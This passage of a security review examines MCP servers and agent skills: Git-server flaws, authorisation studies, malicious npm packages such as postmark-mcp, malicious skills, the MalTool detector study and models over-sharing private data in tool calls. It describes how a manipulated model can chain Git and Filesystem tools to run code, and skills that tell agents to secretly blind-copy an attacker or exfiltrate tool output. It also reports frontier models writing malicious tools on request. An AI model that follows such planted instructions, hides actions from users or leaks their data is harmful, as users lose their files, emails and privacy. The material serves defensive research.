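Neither a better-trained model nor a dialog that asks the user to approve tool calls would have helped here, because no model wrote the dangerous value. The flaw also exposes the user's other tools, because mcp-remote runs under the same account as the user's local servers. A command that arrives through one bad server can read the configuration file with the keys for all the others. OX Security, another security company, later traced command-execution flaws to the way MCP's software libraries start local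 servers.

### Three flaws in the reference Git server

The MCP project maintains several reference servers, which Anthropic first wrote as examples for developers. One of them lets an agent work with Git, the standard program for recording changes to code. Cyata, a company that sells security for AI agents, reported three flaws in the Git server in June 2025 and published them in January 2026.

| Flaw | Missing check | What a harmful argument could do | Repair |
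|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init`, which creates a repository, accepted any folder | Turn a private folder, such as the one with the user's SSH keys, into a repository that other Git tools could read | The maintainers removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed values straight to the Git program | Pose as an option for Git, for example one that overwrites a file | The server rejects values that look like options |
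| CVE-2025-68145 | A setting that limited the server to one repository did not apply to the path in each call | Open any other repository the user's account could reach | The server compares each path with the permitted one |

The maintainers had patched all three by December 2025. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) dates the removal of `git_init` to a September release.

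In CVE-2025-68145, users could restrict the server to one project in its configuration, but the code that handled each call didn't enforce the restriction. A user who had set it would have thought the server couldn't access her other code.

#### What the Filesystem server added

The flaws in the Git server alone could let an attacker read or overwrite files. Cyata showed that if the agent also had the reference Filesystem server, the attacker could run programs too.

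The attack relies on a normal feature of Git. A repository's settings can name a program, called a filter, that Git runs on files when the user stages them, meaning that she marks them for the next saved version. The Git server could create a repository and stage files, but it had no tool for writing chosen text into the settings. The Filesystem server could write text files but not run programs. A model under an attacker's influence could combine them:

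1. It calls `git_init` to create a repository in a folder where the Filesystem server may write.
2. It uses the Filesystem server to write a script, along with settings that name the script as a filter.
3. It calls `git_add` to stage a file, and Git runs the script.

Neither server offers a tool for running commands, so a user who checked both tool lists would not have found this ability. To start the chain, the attacker only had to get the model to read some text, for instance on a project's introductory page.

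Removing `git_init` closes this route, but using the Git and Filesystem servers together may still be risky because a folder open to the Filesystem server may already contain a repository. If the file tool can change that repository's settings, Git will probably still run any command set there. A maintainer who reviews only the Git server would have no reason to look for this risk.

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *MCP-in-SoS* that agents amplify ordinary flaws, because a model can chain calls in an order no programmer planned. They also found that different types of weakness often occur together in the same server. This overlap is weaker evidence than Cyata's demonstration, since two flaws in one server don't necessarily form a usable chain.

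#### A fourth flaw and a faulty prefix

Huang, Tang and colleagues describe a flaw that the December patches missed, CVE-2026-27735, in the `git_add` tool. The patched server checked which repository a call named, but not whether the files to be staged were inside it. An attacker could name the correct repository and a file elsewhere on the disk. `git_add` would copy the file's contents into Git's storage, and a second tool that displays staged changes would return them to the model. A January 2026 release fixed this by staging files through the Git program itself, which rejects files outside the repository.

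In 2025, the Filesystem server had a faulty permission check that tested whether a requested path began with the same characters as the permitted folder's path. If the user gave the agent access to a folder called `work`, the agent could also access a neighbouring folder called `work-private`. Programmers avoid this mistake by resolving both paths to their full form and comparing them folder by folder.

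### Who is calling the server?

The Git flaws concern what a call is allowed to do. A server must also check who sent the call, and many servers do this badly in one of three ways.

A server with a shared token uses one powerful credential for every caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Slack server and a server for Amazon cloud costs that sign in once at startup. Anyone who can reach such a server can then read or post messages, or query spending, under that account. Slack and Amazon receive the same valid credential for every request, so they cannot tell one caller from another.

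In token passthrough, a server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it to an outside service. A token stolen elsewhere may therefore work on this server, and the outside service's records may show the wrong program as the source of the request. MCP's authorization rules forbid token passthrough.

With cached authorisation, the server checks permission once and reuses the result. If a user approves access in the morning, the same approval covers a different program that reaches the server in the afternoon. Huang, Dai and colleagues call the underlying problem caller identity confusion, in which a server applies one caller's permission to another caller's requests. They don't blame MCP's specification, which leaves the details to each server's developer.

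#### The study of 6,137 servers

To measure the problem, the researchers collected the code of 6,137 servers written in Python and JavaScript. Their program traced the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for a permission check on that path. When it couldn't tell from the code whether there was a check, the program ran the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded without a new check.

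It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as vulnerable, with three types of failure.

| Type of failure | How the server behaves | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | It runs the tool without any check | 1,279 |
| Cached authorisation | It checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| Inconsistent runtime authorisation | It checks while running, but relies on remembered state or covers only some calls | 1,639 |

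The three counts add up to 3,160, more than the 2,846 vulnerable servers, so some servers must fail in more than one way. The breakdown also covers fewer servers than the headline figure. Its 2,554 secure servers and the 2,846 vulnerable ones total 5,400, which would make the vulnerable share 52.7%.

The paper's counts don't support its summary's claim that most servers rely on lasting authorisation. The last two rows cover at most 1,881 of the 5,400 servers, or 35%, even if no server appears in both. Popular servers did no better than obscure ones. About 35% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group had only 66 servers.

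A manual check of 100 sampled projects showed that the program found over 90% of the authorisation code, with false positive rates below 5%. It is less certain how often a missing check matters in practice. An attacker must be able to send calls to the server, but many servers in the collection run locally and communicate only with the host that started them. Some also have nothing worth protecting. The 46.4% measures only a pattern in code, so the share of servers that a stranger could exploit is probably much lower.

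In a smaller test of 87 MCP projects with over 1,000 stars, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Other people had already reported two of the eight.

The researchers suggest tying permission to the session that begins with MCP's opening handshake. The July 2026 revision removed both the session and the handshake, so a server on the new version has to check the caller with every request. Even a perfect caller check would not stop the Git attack, because those calls came from the user's own host. The server also needs to check separately that the arguments stay within the tool's proper scope.

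### Servers on the public internet

A missing identity check is most dangerous on a server that anyone can reach. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla looked for such servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. He gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and records of website certificates, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. He then actively tested 414 of them, for example by sending a fragment of a database command in place of a search term.

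Padilla found 68 flaws that he considered reportable. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give developers time to fix them. One of the public cases is a document-search server that passed search terms to its database unchecked. When Padilla included a database condition in a search term, the response was much larger than normal, which showed that the database had run the condition. In another case, a server that usually responded in 0.3 seconds took 11.9 seconds when he directed it to an internal address where Amazon's cloud keeps credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

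Some of the 91.8% of tested servers that lacked OAuth check a simpler key instead. In the one scan that measured open access directly, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools that anyone could call without a credential.

Padilla's selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. He left out servers that refused his test messages, and many of those probably refused because they required a login. Some of the servers he did test may provide only public information, which needs no login.

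He also counted 687 tools that advertise the ability to run system commands without a login. These are more worrying, because there is hardly ever a good reason to offer that to strangers. He identified them mainly by their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands, so some may be less powerful than they sound.

Padilla alone wrote the testing program, judged its results and decided which flaws to report, and he acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. He has published his software so that others can repeat the study, but they can't use the same set of servers, because 193 of the 464 he confirmed on 21 July had disappeared three days later.

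### Files outside a tool's stated scope

The Git server's `git_add` tool promised to stage files from a repository and could read files from anywhere. Huang, Tang and colleagues looked for the same gap across the ecosystem in work from October 2026, and they give it an exact definition. For a tool *t* in a deployment *d*, let Reach(*t*) be all the file operations that attacker-influenced arguments can trigger, and let *B*(*t*; *d*) be the operations that the tool's description and its set-up justify. The tool has the flaw, which they call filesystem capability laundering, when

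Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*; *d*),

that is, when at least one reachable operation lies outside the justified ones.

The hard part is determining *B*, because few descriptions spell out which folders a tool may use. The researchers had a language model draft a boundary for each tool from its description, its arguments and the way it starts. They then placed a fake credential outside the boundary and required three results before they counted a flaw:

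1. Without a sandbox, the harmful call succeeds, normally by returning the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox that enforces the boundary, a harmless call still works.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the harmful call fails.

They confirmed 150 cases in this way. In 144 of them, a plain file path was enough, and the other six required a specially prepared document or image. In 38 cases, the server had a check, but the attack got past it.

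Of the 4,806 servers that the researchers managed to start and sort, 787 (16.4%) could handle files even though files were not their stated category. The researchers treat this only as a reason to look closer, since a server may need file access for a legitimate purpose, such as saving an assistant's notes. The 150 confirmed cases are better evidence of real flaws, but they count pairs of tools and boundaries, not servers. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the inferred boundaries were. If the model drew one too tightly, a legitimate file access would count as a flaw.

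### The 253 flaws and the 53 disclosed before them

The largest set of flaws that researchers have individually reproduced also dates from October 2026. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) is a news report on these flaws, and its figures come from Ananto and colleagues' paper on their testing program, ToFu.

ToFu uses fuzzing, which runs a program with many generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a file tool that opens a forbidden file doesn't crash. ToFu therefore derives its tests from the tool's description. If an argument is meant to be a path inside a workspace, ToFu supplies paths that lead outside it and records which files the tool opens. A language model helps choose the tests, and fixed rules determine whether a result counts as a violation.

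The researchers began with 13,875 records of MCP projects. After they removed duplicates, obscure projects and languages ToFu doesn't support, 1,404 projects with at least one tool remained. They could execute tools from 417 of these, and 273 of those had at least one call that succeeded without being blocked by a missing account or other obstacle. ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed these by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers.

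During the tests, one server deleted files on the researchers' computer that were outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions that it hadn't opened.

The types of flaw differ sharply from those in Shi and colleagues' study of 53 vulnerabilities disclosed in 45 servers by February 2026.

| Type of flaw | 53 disclosed vulnerabilities | 253 flaws found by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (input runs as a system command) | 27 | 3 |
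| Path traversal (input leads to a file outside the permitted folder) | 9 | 64 |
| SSRF | 3 | 7 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | – |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a server on the visitor's own machine) | 4 | – |
| Code or database injection | 4 | – |
| Reflected output (the tool returns hostile text unaltered) | – | 115 |
| Log injection (input forges entries in the server's log) | – | 58 |
| Data sent out | – | 5 |
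| Leftover temporary file | – | 1 |

Command injection makes up half of the disclosed vulnerabilities but only about 1% of the 253 that ToFu found. People who look for flaws by hand probably concentrate on the most damaging kind and report it first, while a program records everything its rules cover. Reflected output and log injection account for 68% of ToFu's total. Both are usually less serious than a stolen file, so the total makes the results sound worse than they are. The 64 path traversals are more serious.

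Three quarters of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied took effect when an agent called a tool, and the rest when it registered one. Developers who fixed a flaw took an average of 37 days after disclosure. Unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable, as happened with Markdownify.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

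Combining these studies into one estimate of how many MCP servers are unsafe would give a meaningless result, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Study | Servers examined | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 public servers that answered test messages | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python projects | At least one weakness found by scanning the code | 86.0% |
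| Huang, Tang and colleagues | 4,292 servers with scan results | At least one suspicious piece of file-handling code | 65.7% |
| Huang, Dai and colleagues | 6,137 servers | Missing or reused authorisation | 46.4% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran without special accounts | At least one reproduced flaw | 43.2% |
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | 4,806 servers that started | File abilities outside the server's stated category | 16.4% |

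A missing login standard, a suspicious line of code and a demonstrated file theft are different problems, and a server can have any one without the others. The samples also overlap because several studies drew on the same public directories, so adding them up would count some servers more than once. Shi and colleagues' study isn't in the table because it began with known flaws and has no total of examined servers from which to calculate a rate.

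Ananto and colleagues reproduced a flaw in 43% of 273 servers, but they counted a server among the 273 only if at least one of its tools returned successfully on a hostile input. This rule could exclude a server for rejecting every hostile input. Measured against all 417 servers whose tools they executed, the share with a reproduced flaw is 28%.

They also ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers. A scanner from Cisco flagged 46 servers, the code analyser CodeQL flagged 95, and a review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. ToFu flagged 118, almost the same number as Claude, but only 71 servers were on both lists. In total, 206 servers (75%) were flagged by at least one method. VIPER-MCP, which has an agent try to carry out each attack, confirmed exploits in 11 servers (4%).

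## Malicious packages and skills, from September 2025

Most of the flaws that scanners found in MCP servers were accidental. In September 2025, Koi, which sells protection against harmful software packages, reported a server whose author had deliberately made it steal email. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in use. Malicious code is harder to find than an accidental flaw because its author can make it look normal and choose when to release it.

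### From a public registry to an agent

Many local MCP servers are npm packages. A developer publishes the package to the registry, users install it, and later versions replace the first. Publishing on npm takes only an account and one command, according to *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) by Semgrep, which sells code scanners.

Users often start a server with `npx`, a program that downloads a package and immediately runs it. Unless the host's configuration specifies an exact version, `npx` may fetch a newer one, so an update can run without anyone approving it. A host could catch a rug pull by comparing a tool's old and new descriptions, but not if only the code has changed.

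Agents can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two large skill registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both crawl public GitHub repositories for skills, and neither vets the skills it collects.

| Step | npm package | Skill on these registries | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The author needs an account and one command | The author puts a folder on GitHub | The author submits the app to a store |
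| Listing | Npm requires no review first | The registry copies the details from GitHub | The store reviews the app first |
| Installation | The code runs with the user's rights | The code runs with the user's rights | The phone confines the app and asks the user about sensitive access |
| Update | The author can release a version at any time | The author can change the folder at any time | The store reviews the new version |

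App stores let some harmful apps through too, but phones keep those apps away from most other apps' data. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) rates vetting as moderate for browser extensions and minimal for npm packages, MCP servers and skills. Of these four, only browser extensions run in a sandbox. For the other three, most checking happens after publication, when security companies scan new releases and report what they find.

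### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets and receipts. Postmark had put its MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, gives the dates of the first two steps:

1. On 15 September 2025, a developer copies Postmark's code and uploads it to npm as `postmark-mcp`. The developer's account has 31 other packages, and the linked GitHub profile looks like that of a working software engineer.
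2. The first 15 versions work as described. On 17 September, version 1.0.16 adds one line of code, which sends the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email.
3. A user asks her agent to send an email. The model calls the tool with the right recipient and text. The server adds the hidden copy and reports success.
4. Koi's software flags the new version, and Koi contacts the developer, who doesn't reply but deletes the package from npm. Koi publishes its findings on 25 September.

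The model could not have noticed the theft, because the extra recipient was not in the tool's description, the call or the result. Asking the user to confirm each call would not have helped either, since the dialog would have shown the email she wanted to send. The attacker also received any data from other tools that the agent had put in the email.

Postmark confirmed that the package was an impostor and that its own service was unaffected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws and malicious packages, supports Koi's account of the theft. It credits Google's open-source security team with the same finding about version 1.0.16.

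The extent of the damage is much less certain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim or counts the stolen emails.

The Hacker News puts the total at 1,643 downloads. The package was on npm for only about ten days, so it could have had 1,500 downloads in one week, but not "every single week", as Koi claimed. Koi also warned that such a tool can be harmless "for months", but the harmless versions of this package lasted about two days. Users may have trusted the package more because of the developer's established account than because of its own record.

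Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from users' computers. If someone had installed version 1.0.16, it kept copying their emails until they uninstalled it.

### Copied names and a compromised official package

The same trick has since appeared with other servers' names. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) and *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) recorded two malicious npm packages, `mcp-server-postgres` and `mcp-server-supabase`. The official packages have a prefix that identifies the publisher, so a user who leaves it out gets the malicious package. Both malicious packages ran a script during installation that collected details such as the computer's name. As with the mcp-remote flaw, the harm happens before any tool call that the user could refuse.

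Semgrep points out that using Postmark's genuine server would have prevented the email theft. But official packages can become malicious too. In November 2025, attackers compromised many npm packages in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud. OSV (2025) lists three compromised versions of the official MCP server from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark that makes software for testing web services.

After attacks earlier that autumn, npm's owner, GitHub, announced stricter logins and new rules for publishing credentials. These changes should make it harder to take over an honest publisher's account, but, as Semgrep notes, they do not stop someone from publishing a copy of a package under an unclaimed name.

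### The Smithery hosting flaw

Smithery, the registry from which Stein collected many of his servers, also hosts servers for their authors. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, discovered that a single malicious submission could give an attacker control of nearly all of them:

1. An author submits a server by giving Smithery a GitHub repository. A configuration file in the repository names the folder from which Smithery should build the server.
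2. Smithery does not check that the folder is inside the repository. GitGuardian names the one above it, which turns out to be the home directory of the account that runs the builds.
3. The build process copies that directory, and GitGuardian finds a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company that runs Smithery's servers.
4. Smithery uses the credential to store finished builds, but it also permits running commands on the servers. The account contains 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers.

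The first mistake was a path traversal like those in the reference Git server. The second violated least privilege and turned a leak from one build machine into access to thousands of servers.

To show what an attacker could gain, GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and found a client's key for the Brave search service. An attacker could have collected keys from the other servers in the same way, or changed the text those servers returned to users' agents. GitGuardian notes that most MCP servers use long-lived keys instead of OAuth, so stolen keys could have remained useful for a long time.

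Smithery replaced the credential the day after GitGuardian reported the flaw and completed its fix a day later. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so the figure of more than 3,000 is the number of applications an attacker could have reached, not the number of thefts.

### How skills differ from MCP tools

Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support them. A skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, contains a short description and instructions in plain language. An agent loads only the description until a task matches it, then reads the full instructions and runs any scripts they specify.

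Liu, Chen and colleagues write that skills, unlike MCP tools, run locally with the user's privileges. That distinction holds for remote MCP servers, but a local MCP server without a sandbox has the same privileges. The more important difference is that a skill consists of instructions the agent is meant to follow, so an agent that ignored all instructions written by strangers could not use their skills. A tool description should explain a function and a tool result should supply data, so an instruction in either is suspicious.

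A skill's instructions can also direct the agent to use tools from other sources. Liu, Chen and colleagues found Email Skill, which used a few sentences of English to instruct the agent to add an attacker's address as a blind-copy recipient without asking or telling the user. `postmark-mcp` did the same thing through a line of code.

Users typically approve a skill once rather than approving each of its actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". In December 2025, Cato CTRL, the research team of a network security company, demonstrated this gap with a skill that was presented as a tool for making animated images but could download and run ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment.

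Liu, Chen and colleagues list this among real-world incidents, although it was a demonstration. One of the two papers attributes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to a harmless-looking skill and the other attributes it to malicious MCP servers, so the campaign is weak evidence about skills.

### How many skills are malicious?

Published counts differ by a factor of more than 100. Two studies, one by Liu, Wang and colleagues and the other by Liu, Chen and colleagues, used skills.rest and skillsmp.com a month apart. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries, including ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count by Cisco of malicious uploads to ClawHub, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) uses malicious samples from ClawHub to test detectors.

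| Source | Where | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Two registries, 31,132 skills | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or careless | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same two registries, 98,380 skills | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | Skills that a program flagged and two researchers judged malicious | 400 |
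| *SKILLLITE*, citing Cisco | ClawHub | Malicious uploads | Over 800 (about 20%) |
| *MalSkillBench* | ClawHub | Malicious skills collected for a benchmark | 703 |

Cisco sells security products and has its own skill scanner. *Agent Skills in the Wild* has two lead authors, one of whom worked at Quantstamp, a security auditing company. The researchers who reported the 0.16% figure worked at universities.

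The 26.1% includes risks such as not specifying which version of a software library to use. Liu, Wang and colleagues say their method cannot reliably distinguish malice from carelessness. It flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which need to do things that look dangerous. The researchers say 5.2% of all skills have patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, but they did not run the skills to confirm it.

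Liu, Chen and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious code and instructions and flagged 4,287. They ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers examined those 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious.

This number is probably too low. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate holds for all 4,130, they missed about 80 attacks, which would raise the share of malicious skills to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. The paper doesn't establish how many of these would have caused harm. If all of them would have, the share would be about 4%.

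The registries removed all 157 skills, which the researchers take as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. The removals are only modest support for this, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill once researchers have reported it.

### The uploads to OpenClaw's registry

The ClawHub figure of 20% implies a registry of only about 4,000 skills, so a few busy attackers could account for a large share of it. *MalSkillBench* supports this explanation, since most of its ClawHub samples came from a few large campaigns. Its count of 703 does not necessarily conflict with Cisco's "over 800", because the benchmark collected samples and did not count every malicious skill. Neither number shows how many people installed the skills.

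One publisher also dominated the other two registries, producing 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. The 0.16% figure therefore depends heavily on one attacker, and a search for the repeated lines could have found more than half of the confirmed cases.

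*MalSkillBench* concludes that most of the ClawHub samples adapted older attacks on software packages. *SKILLLITE* summarises a separate case that CERT-EU, the computer security team for the European Union's institutions, described in June 2026. In this case, a skill called DeepSeek-Claw tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

Some attacks take advantage of the agent itself. One ClawHub skill, `project-init`, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Liu, Chen and colleagues found another, Hooks Automation, which used a Claude Code feature to monitor every tool call and send the results to an outside server. Installing it exposed data from all of a user's tools, including those from companies the user had good reason to trust.

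These researchers found that 84% of the harmful elements were in `SKILL.md` files and less than 9% were in scripts, so a scanner that examines only code would miss most of them. Registries' own checks have also missed malicious skills. *MalSkills* reports that 262 of its 400 malicious skills were in three registries that claim to have security checks.

### MalTool's laboratory-built tools

Samples from the wild mostly show what a few attackers chose to do. To test detectors against a wider range of behaviour, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, had language models write malicious tools. They defined 13 behaviours in three groups:

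- Against confidentiality, a tool sends its inputs to an attacker, saves them for later theft, sends out local files, searches for credentials or misuses them.
- Against integrity, it adds false records to the agent's memory, deletes files or records, or downloads a program.
- Against availability, it occupies the processor or graphics chip, delays its answer or encrypts files.

Several of these attacks work because a local tool can read the user's files, which may include credentials and the agent's stored memory.

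A separate program, the verifier, ran each generated tool with artificial data and checked whether the harm occurred. For example, it checked whether a test server received the contents of a file. It also rejected tools that were too similar to earlier ones. To compare two tools, *A* and *B*, it broke their code into structural fragments, ignoring variable names, and calculated

J(*A*, *B*) = Σ min(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ) / Σ max(*A*ₛ, *B*ₛ),

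where *A*ₛ and *B*ₛ are the number of times fragment *s* appears in each tool and the sums run over all fragments. Identical structures score 1, and structures with nothing in common score 0. The verifier rejected any tool that scored above 0.7 against an earlier one.

Hu and colleagues generated 100 tools for each behaviour, or 1,300 in total. They then inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools, at points where they would always run. They tested 130 of these Trojan tools by hand, and all performed both their advertised task and the malicious one.

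Safety training did not prevent GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro from writing malicious code, even though the prompt openly asked for it. The models could produce all 13 behaviours for less than four cents per tool.

### How well detectors found them

Hu and colleagues tested six detectors. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in code, and the scanners from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group use language models to examine agent tools. The table averages the paper's miss rates over the 13 behaviours. The last column covers 1,147 repositories of real tools that the researchers assumed were harmless.

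| Detector | Generated tools missed | Trojan tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

All six together caught 92% of the Trojan tools but also flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories. The researchers inspected 200 of the flagged harmless tools and found nothing malicious, so most of these were false alarms. Some Trojans probably triggered an alarm because of the original tool's code rather than the malicious function.

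False alarms matter more when malicious tools are rare. If 0.16% of tools were malicious, as in the count of confirmed skills, only about one in 450 tools flagged by the combined scanner would be malicious. Cisco's scanner alone would raise that to about one in 11 but miss nearly two thirds of the Trojans.

Cisco's results also varied greatly by behaviour. Its scanner missed 5% of the generated tools that sent their inputs to an outside address and 7% of those that sent out local files, but it missed every tool that overloaded the processor or graphics chip. An average over all 13 behaviours therefore understates how well it detects direct data theft.

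The test also included functions that are harmful only in context, such as adding a row to a database or waiting for a minute before answering. Many legitimate programs do the same, so a detector that flagged them all would be useless. The generated tools sent stolen data to an address on the same computer, which some detectors may have been less likely to flag than a real attacker's address.

None of the 13 behaviours closely matches the theft by `postmark-mcp`. That server was supposed to send email, and it sent the stolen copies through the same service as the legitimate messages, so a detector could not have relied on an unfamiliar network connection.

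## Private data passed to tools, 2023 to 2026

The operator of a genuine remote tool receives the arguments of every call, so it can get personal data without hidden code like the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied other people's emails. The model writes those arguments and often includes more personal data than the tool needs, which is called over-sharing. This requires no break-in, and the user still gets a correct answer. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT sent information about a user's health problems to the Magic plugin to arrange a trip.

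### One request, two sets of arguments

Suppose the user of the four-tool assistant has saved an invoice from the Zurich clinic that is treating her mother for cancer. She asks the assistant for the total in euros and whether the clinic takes credit cards, and tells it to mail both answers to her sister. Suppose also the converter's author has added an optional text argument called `note`.

| Tool | Who receives the arguments | Minimum | Over-shared |
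|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | A program on her own machine | The path of the invoice | The path of a folder with all her mother's medical letters |
| Currency converter | Its author's code | 4,200, CHF, EUR | The same, with "chemotherapy invoice" and her mother's name in `note` |
| Web reader | The host's company, then the website | The address of the clinic's payment page | A search address containing her mother's name, the clinic and the treatment |
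| Mail tool | The mail provider, then her sister | Her sister's address and the two answers | The same, with the full invoice, including the diagnosis and insurance number |

Both sets of calls produce the answers she wanted, so she can't tell from them which set the model wrote. Even from the minimal set, the company behind the web reader learns that one of its users looked up a cancer clinic.

The converter's three original arguments leave almost no room for over-sharing, but a free-text field like `note` accepts any text. Shayesteh and Wilson examined 2,344 specifications of tools for custom versions of ChatGPT and found at least one loosely defined text field in 36.9% of them (cited in Fu and Fu, 2026, *ArguShield*).

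An agent can send a single tool more private data than the task requires. Someone who sees the calls to several tools can also combine them into a profile of the user, and any recipient can pass the data on to another agent or service.

### What custom GPTs collected in 2024

The early evidence comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up, and from Actions, the tools that connect them to outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions collected in May 2024. Fewer than 5% of the GPTs had any Actions, and 83% of the Actions came from someone other than the GPT's maker.

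The researchers used GPT-4o to assign each argument to one of 145 data types based on its description. About half of the Actions requested five or more items, and a fifth requested ten or more. These figures describe what the Actions were built to receive, because the researchers did not record what ChatGPT actually sent.

One of the GPTs tested by hand, Healthy Chef, suggested recipes. It had one Action for finding recipes and another, Adzedek, for advertising. The recipe Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the whole query, including health details.

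The paper reports that 9.1% of GPTs had Actions that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. According to its table, this is a share of the GPTs with Actions, so it is about 0.4% of all GPTs. Most of these cases involved API keys, which programs use to log in to a service, and only 0.7% involved passwords.

OpenAI required every Action to have a privacy policy, but only 5.8% of Actions had one that covered all the data they collected. The paper describes these policies as clear, but some mentioned the data only vaguely, so the share with fully clear policies must be lower. However, the program that compared policies with data sometimes didn't count "all user input" as covering the user's query, so it probably reported some false omissions.

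### How often models over-share

An Action that requests a lot of data receives it only if the model supplies it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested how readily models do this by giving three models suitable tools and 20 everyday requests that contained personal details. The table shows the share of calls that included at least one unnecessary private item.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to protect privacy |
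|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When the user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned her anxiety and panic attacks in the email. Li and Xu attribute over-sharing to the helpfulness that makes agents useful, since a model that includes all its context is less likely to leave out something the task needs.

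The rates would be lower in ordinary use, where many requests contain nothing private. The three models date from 2024, but Fu and Fu found similar behaviour in models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.7-Code. They tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without protection, the models completed 96% of the tasks but released, at an average rate of about 80%, data that they should have withheld or asked about.

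Adding a privacy instruction lowered that rate to 8% or less for every model, but the models then completed only 48% to 87% of the tasks. The newer models seem to follow such instructions more strictly than Llama 3.3 did, even withholding data that the tool needs, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Rewriting calls before they leave

ToolMinimize is a program that checks and edits each call after the model has written it. Li and Xu designed it mainly against an operator who runs the tool correctly but keeps the arguments and uses them for profiling, resale or surveillance. A scan of the tool's code or behaviour would find nothing wrong with such an operator, so the only protection is to send less. The program works in four steps:

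1. It searches the arguments for ten categories of private data. Besides patterns such as phone numbers, it looks for sensitive places, since the name of a cancer hospital can reveal a diagnosis.
2. It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. It uses the tool's schema and some rules for common types of tool to decide what the tool needs. If the schema doesn't state the minimum, the program starts by treating required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary.
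4. It deletes unnecessary values, makes them less precise, shortens them or replaces them with placeholders.

The privacy cost is the sum, over all private items *p* that the program detects in a call, of

*S*(*p*) × *E* × *N*(*p*).

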